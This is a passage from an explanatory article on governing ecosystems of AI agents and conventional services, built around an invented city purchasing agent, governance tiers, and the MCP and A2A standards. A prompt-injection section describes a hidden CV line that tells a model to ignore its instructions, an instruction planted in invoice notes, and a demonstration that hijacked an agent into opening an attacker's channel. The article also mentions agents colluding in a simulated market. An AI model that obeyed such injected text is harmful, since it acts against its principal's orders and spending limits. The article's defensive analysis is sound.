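# Governing mixed ecosystems of AI agents and ordinary software

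## What a mixed ecosystem of agents and ordinary software is

A mixed ecosystem of AI agents and ordinary software is a set of programs, often from several companies, that can find and use one another. Ordinary programs follow steps that a developer wrote in advance. In an agent, a language model chooses the next step. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it is given. Companies and public bodies have long connected ordinary programs, so that a web shop can call a payment system, which can then call a bank's system. Agents now work alongside these programs, placing orders, changing records and passing work to other agents. Governing such an ecosystem means deciding which programs may take part, what each may do, how anyone can check what they do, and who is responsible for the result.

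The problem of governing agents alongside ordinary software is older than language models. Kampik, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web*, distinguished agents, which pursue goals, from "artefacts", the resources and tools that agents use. They observed that nobody can control all the agents on the web centrally, because the agents' activity crosses jurisdictions. In their example, a vaccination campaign, a patient registered in one country asks for an appointment in another, and the software has to reconcile two sets of health rules. At that time, industry had barely begun to use researchers' tools for programming such agents. Beheshti, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing*, argue that language models changed this, because agents built on them are the first to combine planning, tool use and memory in a form that ordinary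 organisations can deploy and instruct in plain language.

### Agents, ordinary services and the harness

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys how researchers use the word "agent" and finds no standard meaning. Companies also define it differently. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as systems in which the model directs its own process and tool use. This lack of agreement matters for governance because the definition determines which software a rule covers.

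An agent, defined narrowly, is software in which a language model repeatedly plans, acts through tools and observes the results in pursuit of a goal. An ordinary service is conventional software that answers a fully specified request as its developers programmed it to. A tool is a function that an agent can call to fetch information or change something outside itself, so an ordinary service becomes a tool once an agent can call it.

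A model by itself only produces text. The harness is the software around the model that turns its output into actions and can check, block or log them. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) expresses this as agent = model + harness, and quotes V. Trivedy of the software company LangChain: "If you're not the model, you're the harness". According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness determines which text the model sees, which tools it may call, where the system keeps its state, when it checks results and when it must stop. An organisation can rarely alter the model, so it restrains an agent mostly through the harness.

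Opinions differ on whether an agent must run in a loop. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) classes a system that answers once and stops as a generator, while *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* counts a single model call as a limiting case of an agent. The stricter view suits rule-making because a program in a loop can act on its own bad answer and then keep acting. Under this view, a product can also become an agent without any change of model. For example, a chatbot that explains the purchasing rules becomes an agent when somebody connects it to the ordering system and lets it run until the order has gone through.

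### An invented example: a city purchasing office

In an invented example, a city's purchasing office runs a buying agent that one company sells and that relies on another company's model. The agent can use the city's finance system, which is an ordinary service, and an outside firm's price-lookup tool. It deals with suppliers' selling agents on a marketplace that many buyers and sellers share. It may spend up to 5,000 euros an order and 40,000 euros a month, and only with approved suppliers.

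Each organisation that supplies a component, such as the model or the price tool, is a provider. The city is the deployer, because it puts the buying agent to work and sets its task. It is also the agent's principal, the party on whose behalf the agent acts. A selling agent's principal is the supplier. The office makes a delegation when it gives the agent a task and limited authority to spend money.

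Suppose a librarian asks for 40 office chairs by the end of the month. One run of the loop might go like this:

1. The harness assembles the model's context, meaning all the text the model receives: the office's standing rules, the librarian's request and a description of each tool.
2. The model writes a short plan and then, in a fixed format, a request to call the price-lookup tool.
3. The harness recognises the request, calls the tool and adds the answer, 105 euros a chair, to the context.
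4. With this longer context the model requests quotes on the marketplace. Three selling agents reply. The cheapest quote, 98 euros, comes from a supplier that the city has not approved, and the next is 110 euros.
5. The model selects the 110-euro quote and requests an order for 4,400 euros. The harness compares that sum with the order limit and with the month's spending so far, and passes the order to the finance system.
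6. The finance system checks the supplier's number and the budget line and returns a confirmation. The model writes a closing message that requests no tool, and the loop ends.

The finance system will respond the same way every time it receives the same order and the same budget. Nobody programmed the agent's sequence of steps, so on another day it might ask for quotes before looking up a price, or never look one up.

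### What a governed ecosystem adds

The city, the marketplace and everyone trading on it form a mixed ecosystem whether or not anyone governs it. Beheshti and colleagues (July 2026) define the governed kind as a varied collection of agentic and conventional services that participants can discover, combine, coordinate and manage "under shared policies, trust frameworks, and interoperability standards". A shared policy might bar any agent on the marketplace from accepting an order above its principal's limit. A trust framework sets out who may vouch for a component, on what evidence, and with what liability if they are wrong. Interoperability standards are the common formats that let components from different companies connect. Two open standards appear throughout the field. AI applications use MCP (Model Context Protocol) to reach tools and data, and agents use A2A (Agent2Agent) to exchange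 messages and hand off tasks.

The definition comes from a manifesto in which ten service-computing researchers set out an engineering doctrine and call on their own research community to lead the field. They report no experiment or field study, and their procurement, healthcare and public-sector cases are illustrations. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reaches much the same position, that interoperability has to come with audit and limits on authority. It is also a perspective paper, and it presents its claims as a map of design pressures, not as measurements. The two groups share a research tradition and agree on what the problem is, but neither paper tests whether the controls it recommends work.

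### What ordinary services already have

Service-oriented computing is the practice of building large systems out of separately run services that call one another over a network. Since the early 2000s, its engineers have worked out how software built by strangers can work together. A provider publishes a contract, a machine-readable description of the requests a service accepts and the replies it gives. The provider lists the contract in a registry, a directory that clients use to find the service and connect to it. A service-level agreement sets targets such as response time and availability, and monitoring shows whether the service meets them. Contracts, registries, service-level agreements and monitoring are four of the seven inheritances from service-oriented computing that Beheshti and colleagues count. The other three are methods for combining services, managing them from design to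 retirement, and governing them.

All of this still applies to the city's finance system. Each item needs more for the buying agent, and the table shows what is added for the four that matter most here.

| Inheritance | Finance system | Buying agent |
|---|---|---|
| Published contract | Lists each request, its fields and its possible replies | Must also state which goals the agent accepts, under what limits, and how uncertain the results are |
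| Discovery | A client searches for a known type of interface | A client searches for something that can achieve a goal |
| Service-level agreement | Covers response time, uptime and cost | Must also cover how often the outcome meets the goal and stays within policy |
| Monitoring | Requests and replies explain most faults | Records must also link each action to the task, the text the model had received and any approval |

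Practice lags well behind the right-hand column. Beheshti and colleagues complain that agents mostly describe their capabilities in informal prose that is unverified and non-binding. Xiong and colleagues point out that even a good contract can describe what a tool does and how to call it, but cannot guarantee that a particular call is authorised or safe in its context. For example, an order for 4,400 euros of chairs and an order for 4,400 euros of fireworks may be equally valid requests to the finance system.

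### Why agents strain the inheritance

Beheshti and colleagues name two properties that distinguish agents from conventional services. The first is goal-directedness, which means that an agent receives a goal and has to work out how to achieve it. The second is emergence, which means that interactions produce system-wide behaviour that no single component's specification predicts.

There is good evidence for the first. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, running each task five times. Where the settings allowed, they turned off the deliberate randomness in the model's choice of words. They scored each agent's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which it completed the task, and averaged the scores over all tasks. An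 agent scores 1 on a task if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three.

Scores were modest for every model, including those from mid-2026. The agents tended to pick similar kinds of action from run to run but to take them in a different order. More capable models still had this problem, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The study lists its limits: its two benchmarks cover a narrow slice of real work, and it tested only one harness design on each.

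The order of steps can matter in purchasing. Suppose the city requires a check that a supplier is approved before anyone commits money. An agent that commits first and checks afterwards has broken the rule, even if it buys the same chairs from the same supplier. Testing the agent once, or looking only at the final purchase, would miss this. Human buyers vary their routine too, but offices have signatures, training and disciplinary rules built around people. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that governance designed for humans does not always carry over to agents.

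Emergence is easier to illustrate than to measure. Suppose the price-lookup tool reports the average price in the latest round of marketplace orders, buying agents accept any quote within 5 percent of that average, and selling agents have settled into quoting 4 percent above it. Each round of orders then raises the average by 4 percent, and after ten rounds the price has risen by 48 percent (1.04¹⁰ ≈ 1.48), even though every component does its job and no specification calls for the increase.

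Fixed pricing programs could produce this spiral without a language model, and the manifesto credits older service research with accounting for the emergent qualities of combined systems. So emergence is probably less new than the manifesto makes it sound. Agents do make it harder to predict, however. An engineer could read a fixed program's pricing rule and predict the climb, but a selling agent's habit of quoting 4 percent high might come from its model, its instructions or the replies it has been getting, and it might not be documented anywhere.

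### Prompt injection

The buying agent also has a weakness that the finance system lacks. Its model receives both the city's orders and everything the agent observes as text. This exposes it to prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly follows text placed in its input as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model may treat that line as a command, even though the recruiter meant the CV as data.

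He compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form reaches a database as a command. Developers can fix the underlying flaw in SQL injection because a database can keep user input separate from commands and never execute it. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next fragment of text from everything in its context, including both the office's rules and the supplier's listing. He therefore thinks prompt injection may never go away completely.

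Defences have still improved, though *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, concludes that they reduce the risk without removing it. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report that attacks reused from a public competition now succeed less than 1 percent of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Their own attacker, a swarm of AI agents that shared findings as they searched for effective wording, succeeded against even the most resistant models they tested. They had switched off Gemini's protections outside the model, so the result applies to the model alone, not to a complete product.

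In a mixed ecosystem, ordinary services can also carry malicious text from one agent to another. A selling agent could put a hidden instruction in the notes field of an invoice. The finance system would store it as plain text, without being affected, and pass it to the buying agent the next time that agent looked up the invoice. David C advises relying on safeguards in ordinary code that constrain what the system can do, whatever the model has read. If the city's 5,000-euro limit exists only in the buying agent's instructions, a cleverly worded listing might lead the agent to ignore it, but the listing could not get around the same limit in the finance system.

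### The four constraints

Beheshti and colleagues put a governed ecosystem under four constraints: cybersecurity, trust, compliance and societal value. They do not define each constraint separately, but their examples and the agencies' guide make the meaning of each reasonably clear.

Cybersecurity requires that the system keep working, and keep its data private and intact, while somebody is trying to abuse it. The agencies describe a hypothetical organisation that has given a procurement agent broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action. The city's price-lookup tool is a minor tool of this kind. The agencies advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access,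 and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

Trust, in this setting, means reliance in proportion to evidence. Beheshti and colleagues want agents to earn it through testing and a track record, with more evidence where more is at stake. A hundred correct orders for printer paper would be some reason to let the agent buy chairs. They would be a poor reason to let it negotiate a building contract. (How much autonomy to allow at each stage is a matter for policy.)

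Compliance means that the agent's actions follow the law and the organisation's own rules, and that the organisation can show this. Beheshti and colleagues warn that a procurement agent may stay within its permissions and still exceed what its organisation meant to delegate. Suppose the city's agent needs 9,800 euros of furniture and places two orders of 4,900 euros. Each order passes the limit check, but if the office's rules treat the two as a single purchase, the agent has broken those rules even though its credentials are valid.

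Societal value covers effects on people who may have no say in the system. For an agent that helps citizens claim benefits, Beheshti and colleagues ask for explanations, a route of appeal and fairness across population groups. In the city's case, the people affected include small suppliers. A local joiner with no selling agent might never receive a request for a quote, even if every order is secure, reliable and lawful.

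The constraints can conflict, as they do over full logging. The agencies recommend monitoring all of an agent's operations, including its internal processes, and David C suggests logs that may hold the model's complete input and output. The security case for this is strong because an investigator who wants to know why the agent paid the wrong supplier needs the exact text it received. But the agencies also warn that agents gather sensitive information in one place, which attracts attackers, and a complete log is another copy of that information. If an employee requests a special chair and encloses a doctor's letter about a back injury, the letter goes into the log. Removing personal details protects the employee, but it may also remove an injected instruction hidden among them. The office could instead keep everything, restrict who may read it and delete it after 90 days, but then the log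 of an attack discovered 100 days later would be gone.

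## Working out whom the rules can bind

The city can decide how long to keep its own agent's logs, but not how long a supplier keeps the logs of the selling agent on the other side of the conversation. So before the purchasing office writes a rule, it has to work out which parties the rule would bind and who could act if one of them broke it.

Strictly speaking, rules bind people and organisations. A selling agent owns nothing a court could take, so a marketplace that wants to fine or expel somebody has to target the supplier. In *Distributed Governance a Principal-Agent approach to data governance*, Knowles, Page and Mitwicki (2023) base a data governance scheme on the same distinction, attaching rights and accountability to principals, who can choose, rather than to software, which only responds to its surroundings.

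Finding the principal gets harder once agents work across several services. Tang and Saadé (2026) write in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* that platform operators and regulators have assumed an identifiable actor with a clear intention and a transaction with a beginning and an end. But an agent may act through several companies' systems, hours after its last instruction, so investigators may find no single click or command that shows who is responsible.

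### Three tiers of common governance

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026) sorts deployments by how much governance the interacting agents have in common. Researchers at Gradient Institute wrote the report for the Australian government. It is a framework drawn from existing research, not an experiment, so it should be judged by whether its distinctions help people decide what to do.

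Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent in the system. It trusts the agents because it knows where each one came from. It can change any permission, read any log and switch the whole system off. The system stays in this tier even if the organisation rents the model or the agent from a vendor, because Reid and colleagues treat the vendor and the deployer as jointly deploying one agent.

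Under federated governance, several organisations run their own agents within an agreed framework, and trust between them depends on that framework. For example, the city relies on a selling agent because the marketplace admitted the supplier and holds it to the marketplace's terms. The agreement covers obligations, liability and disputes, while shared infrastructure supplies message formats, identity checks and monitoring. Each participant controls its own agents, but only the framework's operator can make everyone keep compatible records or suspend an offender. The paper compares this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators but is routine because both work under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization.

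An open environment has no common authority, and an agent has no basis for trusting a party it cannot verify. A deployer can restrict its agent to a few tools and fixed procedures, so that a hostile stranger gains little by fooling it. Or the deployer can run a more capable agent that relies on polycentric governance, in which independent parties voluntarily adopt the same standards and check one another's credentials. The technical standards for such credentials are mature, but no widely trusted body issues them to agents, so restricting the agent is the more realistic choice for now.

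An organisation enters a tier by choosing where to deploy. Buying a more capable model does not move it. What does change with the tier is how well the organisation can carry out four practices that Reid and colleagues single out:

- Attribution is working out which agents and principals caused an outcome.
- Authorisation is making sure that each agent acts with a principal's mandate.
- Oversight is keeping agents' activity visible to people who can step in.
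- Evaluation is testing whether the system is fit for its purpose, before and during use.

| Practice | One organisation | Shared framework | No common authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The deployer joins up its own logs | Participants sign their own records, and a shared identity system connects them | Many agents carry no identity that anyone can verify |
| Authorisation | The deployer grants and withdraws every permission | The deployer cannot undo a completed deal alone, though a cooling-off period gives it time to object | Nobody has the standing to shut down stray copies of an agent everywhere |
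| Oversight | The deployer can see everything, if its staff can keep up | The framework's operator can watch for patterns that no participant sees alone | Nobody is placed to watch the whole population |
| Evaluation | The deployer tests all its agents together | Participants test jointly, or each simulates the others | Tests go stale as unknown agents arrive and adapt |

### Classifying the links

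Reid and colleagues set the tier by the minimum common governance that binds any two agents in an interaction. They use the minimum because strict rules at one end cannot make up for missing rules at the other, so only a rule that binds both agents can support a promise about their interaction. Suppose the city keeps its agent's messages for a year, a supplier deletes its own after a week, and the marketplace requires nothing. On the eighth day, the supplier's record of the negotiation is gone, and the city cannot show what the selling agent had been told to do.

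The paper defines a link as any channel through which one agent affects another, including a shared file. It applies the tiers to links between agents. The table below extends them to the ordinary services and people in the purchasing example, because the same question about common rules arises there.

| What the buying agent is linked to | Rules that both ends share | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Its model, and the company that sells the agent | The city's contracts with its vendors | Singular |
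| The finance system | The city's own rules | Singular, for data the city itself enters |
| The librarian who wants chairs | The city's staff rules | Singular, as long as a person or a city-run agent writes the request |
| The price-lookup tool | A contract between the city and the outside firm | Federated, or open if the city merely found the tool in a public listing |
| Selling agents on the marketplace | The marketplace's terms | Federated |
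| Other buying agents, whose orders shift the average price | The marketplace's terms | Federated |
| Selling agents, through invoices stored in the finance system | The marketplace's terms or a supply contract | Federated, or open if the sender has agreed to neither |
| A web page that the agent opens from a link in a quote | None | Open |

Two of these are easy to get wrong. The supplier with the 98-euro chairs accepted the marketplace's terms, so its link is federated like the others. The city has not approved this supplier, but approval is a separate decision. The finance system is the more dangerous case. The city owns it and runs the buying agent, so an inventory that recorded only who owns each end would mark the connection as singular, even though the invoices stored there carry suppliers' text to the agent.

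A link can also change tier while the system is running. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration by Zenity Labs, a security research group, on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents. The researchers used prompt injection to make an OpenClaw agent set up a new Telegram connection and take messages from an attacker's bot. In a milder case, a selling agent could invite the city's agent to finish the negotiation on the supplier's own server, where the marketplace's terms may no longer apply.

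A supplier may replace its sales desk staff with an agent within months, with no other technical change, and the city has no sure way of finding out. Warning signs include replies that arrive within seconds at any hour, connections to addresses missing from the inventory, and a dispute in which nobody can name the document that settles it.

### Four ways to share authority

Somebody has to supply the common rules for a link that crosses the city's boundary. The oldest method is a contract between peers. The city and a regular supplier can agree on what their agents may commit to and who bears the loss from a mistaken order. Reid and colleagues report a similar arrangement already in use, in which agents from the company Pactum negotiate with suppliers for Walmart within set limits, although people still respond for the suppliers.

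Contracts can be exact, but each buyer needs a separate one with each supplier. Twenty buyers and fifty suppliers would need 1,000 contracts, but only 70 if each signed with a single marketplace instead. A contract also covers only its two parties, so a harmful pattern across the whole market might not breach any contract. Agents can misunderstand even a well-formed message. If one reads "deadline" as the date of dispatch and the other as the date of delivery, each will act correctly on its own reading, and neither will report an error. Reid and colleagues advise participants to define such terms in their agreement.

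A platform operator can reject a malformed order, suspend a seller at once and compare prices across all participants, which no pair of traders can do. The drawback is the power this gives the operator. Knowles and colleagues, writing about data platforms, object that such companies process data where outsiders can't see and have a commercial reason to keep seeking more of it. Users go along because the service is useful today and the risk is distant. Knowles and colleagues would give authority to communities of principals, and build authentication and shared meanings into the network itself, so that people depend less on any one platform. Their model is conceptual, but their concern also applies to a marketplace whose operator can see how every buyer negotiates.

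Unlike any other participant, a platform that enters its own agents in the market also writes the terms, ranks the offers and decides whom to suspend. Reid and colleagues, who put market failures outside their scope, are too relaxed in treating such a platform as just another participant.

A consortium, in which the participants write the rules together, avoids handing that power to one company. It works best when they want the same thing. In a 2025 trial run by Swift, the bank messaging network, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. All of them wanted less fraud. Buyers and sellers want different prices, and here a consortium meets a limit that better drafting cannot remove. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, recalls a theorem that Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983. It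 concerns one buyer and one seller, each of whom privately knows their own limit, when neither can be sure in advance that a deal is worth making. No bargaining rules under which both do best by revealing their limits truthfully can also guarantee all of the following:

- every trade that would benefit the pair goes ahead
- nobody has to subsidise the trading
- neither side expects to lose by taking part

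The city and a supplier may fail to agree even if the city would pay up to 110 euros a chair and the supplier would accept 105, because each gains by hiding its limit. The theorem holds whoever writes the rules. A consortium must also get buyers and sellers to agree on which guarantee to give up.

That leaves voluntary standards, which need no central authority but have a mixed record. Kampik and colleagues recall the Platform for Privacy Preferences, a format in which websites could state their privacy practices for software to read. It failed, and its specification has been obsolete since 2018. A body called FIPA produced agent communication standards that found little use outside universities. Reid and colleagues point to a success, Let's Encrypt, a free, automated service that issues the certificates behind secure web connections and became nearly universal.

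The difference may be that a website gains from a certificate whatever its rivals do. But an organisation that voluntarily limits what its agents take from a shared resource loses out to those that do not. In GovSim, a simulation that Reid and colleagues cite, language-model agents with neutral instructions shared a renewable resource such as a fishery and usually exhausted it quickly, though a sustainable strategy was available. Voluntary standards therefore look better suited to message formats and identity than to limits on what agents may take. For the city, the marketplace's terms and direct contracts with a few large suppliers would cover most of the need.

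### Norms, constitutions and institutions for agents

Kampik and colleagues proposed a different kind of rule for each sort of participant: policies for ordinary services, preferences for agents, and norms for the organisations that agents join. In their vaccination example, a policy controls who can take doses from the freezer. A physician's agent chooses according to its preferences. The vaccination centre is an organisation whose norms give each role its duties and permissions, and any agent can read these norms before it joins.

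An agent might ignore a norm or face two that conflict. The physician must not favour relatives, for instance, but a thawed dose will spoil if no one else is there to receive it. The paper therefore separates enforcement, which prevents a violation, from compliance checking, which finds it afterwards. The finance system enforces the 5,000-euro limit by refusing any order that breaks it. A marketplace rule against withdrawing an accepted quote is harder to enforce, and the operator may only be able to penalise a seller after it breaks the rule.

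Kampik and colleagues worked through their scheme on paper but did not build it. They also left open whether norms might change faster than the people in charge can assess them if agents can propose the changes. That question has become more pressing.

Ghoroghi's proposal, in a version dated December 2026, is stricter. Its subject is buildings, where agents for tenants, owners and energy suppliers share the same heating. Ghoroghi defines a constitution as a set of machine-readable rules that meet four conditions:

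1. They bind every admitted agent, whoever built it.
2. They govern how participants make and change ordinary rules.
3. They are harder to amend than ordinary rules.
4. Machinery separate from the agents enforces them while the system runs.

This differs from Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a method for training a single model's behaviour. In the building, a tenant's agent might have the power to relax the agreed temperature range by up to one degree, with that limit set by a rule that is harder to change. A simulation of the building would check each command before the heating carried it out. Ghoroghi puts a rule in the constitution if the worst harm that could come from letting those present change it, typically harm to absent or future people, is greater than the worst harm that could come from making it rigid.

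Ghoroghi acknowledges that blocking a bad command does not guarantee a good temperature. The simulation may be wrong, or the room may cool while the system refuses a command, so the design also needs a safe fallback and a way to appeal. The paper is a research agenda, so we do not yet know whether owners and tenants would accept such a constitution.

*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) starts from the sociologist Talcott Parsons's view that a lasting society must secure resources, pursue collective goals, coordinate its members and preserve its values. Ruan derives sixteen institutions from these functions and splits each into four, giving a 64-item checklist. Ruan found that the online ecosystem around OpenClaw covered at most 19 percent of it, about 12 items, with no coordination between the institutions. The figure measures how far the ecosystem is from one theory's ideal, based on one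 author's yes-or-no readings of public documents. It does not show that any missing institution would have prevented harm.

Other researchers have built constitutions and run them, in simulation:

- *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) treats a constitution as a list of plain-language rules in order of priority, and uses a search program to look for lists that keep a simulated society stable.
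- *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (2026) gives two factions separate constitutions and revises each in turn against the other's latest version. In a public goods game, everyone benefits from a common pot, so each player is tempted to let others pay.
- *Internal vs. External* (2026) starts from a blank constitution and compares amendments that the agents debate and vote on with rules that an outside search program writes.

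In these experiments the constitution is text that the agents read, so it constrains them only as far as they follow it. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested whether written rules are enough in a simulated market where sellers could collude by dividing up the trade. It compared no rules, a prohibition in the agents' prompts, and a published rule set that separate software enforced during trading. The enforced rules reduced market division more than either alternative.

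These results apply only partly to a real marketplace. Each research team controlled every agent in its simulation, so even a simulated society with many factions is a case of singular governance. The experiments can show which rules work once everyone is subject to them, but not whether competing companies would submit to them.

### How common shared deployments are

Reid and colleagues also consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that sell agents. They describe the result as a snapshot of mid-2026. Two kinds of deployment dominated. Agents inside organisations helped staff with coding, research and scheduling, where a person or a program could check the output. Agents that served people outside were tightly restricted, and either extracted information from submitted documents or answered customers' questions from a handbook.

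Deliberate coordination between agents was rare. The main exception was coding, where one agent handed parts of a job to several others. Some customer-service systems passed a query from a routing agent to a specialist, but usually only one agent was active at a time, and it received the whole conversation so far. The authors had yet to see an organisation intentionally connect agents across several business functions. Most of the start-ups they knew of also sold tightly restricted agents.

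This evidence is thin, because the report thanks ten people by name for advice on industry practice but doesn't show how common any practice is. Organisations may also have connected more systems since it was written. But the companies consulted had little obvious reason to play down their progress, and the finding agrees with the report's other examples, in which a person is usually still on one side of the deal.

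Consumer figures look far larger. Ruan cites a study of Moltbook, a social network for agents, that counted more than 770,000 registered agents. Only about 12 percent were active during the study, and their attempts at cooperative tasks succeeded 6.7 percent of the time. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who traced a later total of more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people. Registrations are therefore a poor measure of how many independent parties a common rule would have to bind.

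Ordinary organisations may first encounter outside agents through payments. Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026. It lets some cardholders authorise an agent to buy things, even from a shop that has never deployed an agent itself. The merchant and the banks can recognise that an agent made the purchase.

Shared institutions may be worth building before they are needed. Reid and colleagues argue that identity systems and emergency stops are easier to put in place while the ecosystem is forming, and Ruan also wants to act before habits become hard to change. But FIPA's standards also came early and few people used them, which is some reason for caution. Kampik and colleagues add that norms fixed in advance tend to lose relevance in open systems that run continuously.

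On the present evidence, most organisations need good control of their own agents and an accurate inventory of their links far more than they need a constitution. The marketplace in the purchasing example is ahead of common practice, and a city that joined such a marketplace would need the terms settled before it placed its first order. The city should also repeat the inventory regularly, because a supplier that replaces its sales staff with an agent may never tell the city.

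## Choosing the standards by which components find and talk to each other

The marketplace's terms bind the city and its suppliers, but their software also needs common formats to exchange quotes. A purchasing office usually picks from published formats rather than designing its own. If those formats have no field for something, such as a spending limit, the office has to handle it elsewhere.

### One purchase, message by message

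The librarian's order for 40 chairs begins with a price lookup. City staff entered the address of the price-lookup tool in the harness months ago, so the agent doesn't have to search for it. The outside firm offers the tool through an MCP server, a program that makes tools or data available to AI applications. The harness sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with a definition like this one:

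```json
{
  "name": "get_unit_price",
  "description": "Average price paid in recent marketplace orders",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "item": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["item"]
  },
  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "price": { "type": "number", "description": "Euros, without tax" }
    },
    "required": ["price"]
  }
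}
```

The layout comes from *Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification released in July 2026. The input schema sets out what a caller must send, and the optional output schema sets out what comes back. When the model outputs a call to look up the price of an office chair, the harness sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and the item, and the server returns 105. If the server can't process the item, it returns an error that the model can use to correct the request and try again.

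To find sellers, the agent next queries the marketplace's registry for agents that quote for office furniture. It gets the addresses of three Agent Cards, which are files in which providers describe their agents. Is It Agent Ready's *Implement A2A Agent Card*, a checklist for web developers, lists the main contents: a name, a version, a description, the addresses and message formats that the agent accepts, its capabilities, and its skills. The supplier of the 110-euro chairs might list a single skill, quoting for office furniture.

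The buying agent then uses A2A to ask each seller for a quote. An explainer from the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts A2A, describes three objects in the standard besides the card. A message carries the city's request. A task is the unit of work. It has an identifier and a state, which changes from submitted to working to completed as the selling agent prepares its quote. An artifact is what the task produces, here an offer of 40 chairs at 110 euros each. The buying agent can check the task's state at any time, and it can also cancel the task.

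The city doesn't see the selling agent's tools, instructions or plans. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls this opaque execution. The opacity lets a supplier keep its pricing methods private, but Xiong and colleagues point out that it also makes faults harder to trace and liability harder to assign. When two agents fail to coordinate, the task's state may not be enough to show why.

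The last step is to place the order. The city's developers describe the finance system's interface in OpenAPI, a common format for documenting how to call a web service and what it returns. The harness sends a supplier number, a budget line and the amount of 4,400 euros, and the finance system returns an order number or a refusal. Developers often put an MCP server in front of such an interface so that an agent can call it like any other tool, but this adds a translation step in which a field can be lost.

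### What the messages leave out

Beheshti and colleagues list what each existing standard still lacks for governing agents. The table compares their list with what the current versions provide.

| Standard | Gaps on their list | What the current version provides |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Terms of delegation, quality measures, evidence of compliance | A server can show each caller only the tools it has permission to use. A tool's definition has no field for how often its answers are right, and a call has none for the task's purpose or budget |
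| A2A | Adjusting trust, managing an agent from launch to retirement, withdrawing authority | Cards carry a version number and may carry a signature. A client can cancel a task |
| OpenAPI | The goals a service can achieve, how uncertain its results are | Requests and replies only |

Their list is mostly right. Cancelling a task in A2A stops one quote but does not withdraw a selling agent's authority to make others. Signatures help less than they may seem to. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a software vendor's guide, explains that signing a card is optional and that a valid signature shows who signed the card and that nobody has altered it since. A supplier can therefore put a valid signature on a card that contains false claims.

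Under the MCP specification, a person "should" always be able to refuse a tool call, but in such documents "should" marks a recommendation and "must" a requirement. A product can therefore conform to MCP and still place orders that nobody has the chance to stop. An office that wants a person to approve payments has to write that into its own contract and build it into its harness.

### Central, federated and web-based discovery

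The buying agent found its sellers in the marketplace's registry, which is only one of the ways to do it.

| Arrangement | Who decides what to list | How a bad component disappears | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central registry | The operator | The operator suspends the entry | The operator can favour its own agents, and an outage stops all searches |
| Federated registries | Each registry, under common rules | One registry suspends the entry and the others have to follow | A lax registry lets bad entries into the rest |
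| Files on the web | Each organisation, for its own components | The organisation takes down its own file | Nobody vets the entries |

A central registry suits a marketplace because a marketplace already has an operator. The technical weak point is how agents connect to the registry. A2A Protocol's *Agent Discovery* described registries in 2025 but did not define a standard way to query them. Emergence AI, which offers its own registry, quotes version 1.0 of the specification as still leaving this open. A buying agent written for one marketplace may therefore need new code to search another.

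Web-based discovery needs no operator. A2A providers publish their cards at a fixed address on their own domains, but a buyer has to know the domain to find them. Agentic Resource Discovery, a draft standard, adds a catalogue file that lists all the agents and MCP servers an organisation offers. Registries can collect these files, so a supplier could write one catalogue and appear in many registries (specification.website, *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)*).

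Federated registries need a way to tell when two entries describe the same agent. The Agent Name Service, which the Linux Foundation took on as a project on 10 November 2026, ties an agent's identity to a domain name, keeps a public log of registrations and covers monitoring for unauthorised changes. Eleven organisations support it. AGNTCY's existing directory can already check these identities, and a search tool built on the service passes the conformance tests for Agentic Resource Discovery. These links between projects are still early. The identity checks establish who runs an agent, but not whether it quotes honestly.

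When an agent searches matters as much as where it searches. *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, distinguishes discovery through settings fixed before a task starts from discovery during the task. Staff can inspect fixed settings in advance. An agent that searches as it works can connect to a party that is missing from the city's inventory and may have accepted no common rules. The city would do well to fix the addresses of its own tools, let the agent search for sellers only in the marketplace's registry, and switch off searches of the wider web.

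### What a registry entry must contain

A provider's description of its own component is a poor basis for governance. The documentation for MCP's Python development kit warns that the identity a server reports is "self-reported and unverified" and that software should use it only for display, logging and debugging. Two servers can also have the same name, as the Model Context Protocol project allows. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Communication Networks*, list what a network would need to know about an agent's request, including which agent is acting, for whom, under what authority and for which task. A registry can settle some of this before trading starts. An entry that lets the marketplace enforce its terms would contain:

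- an identifier and version number that no other entry uses
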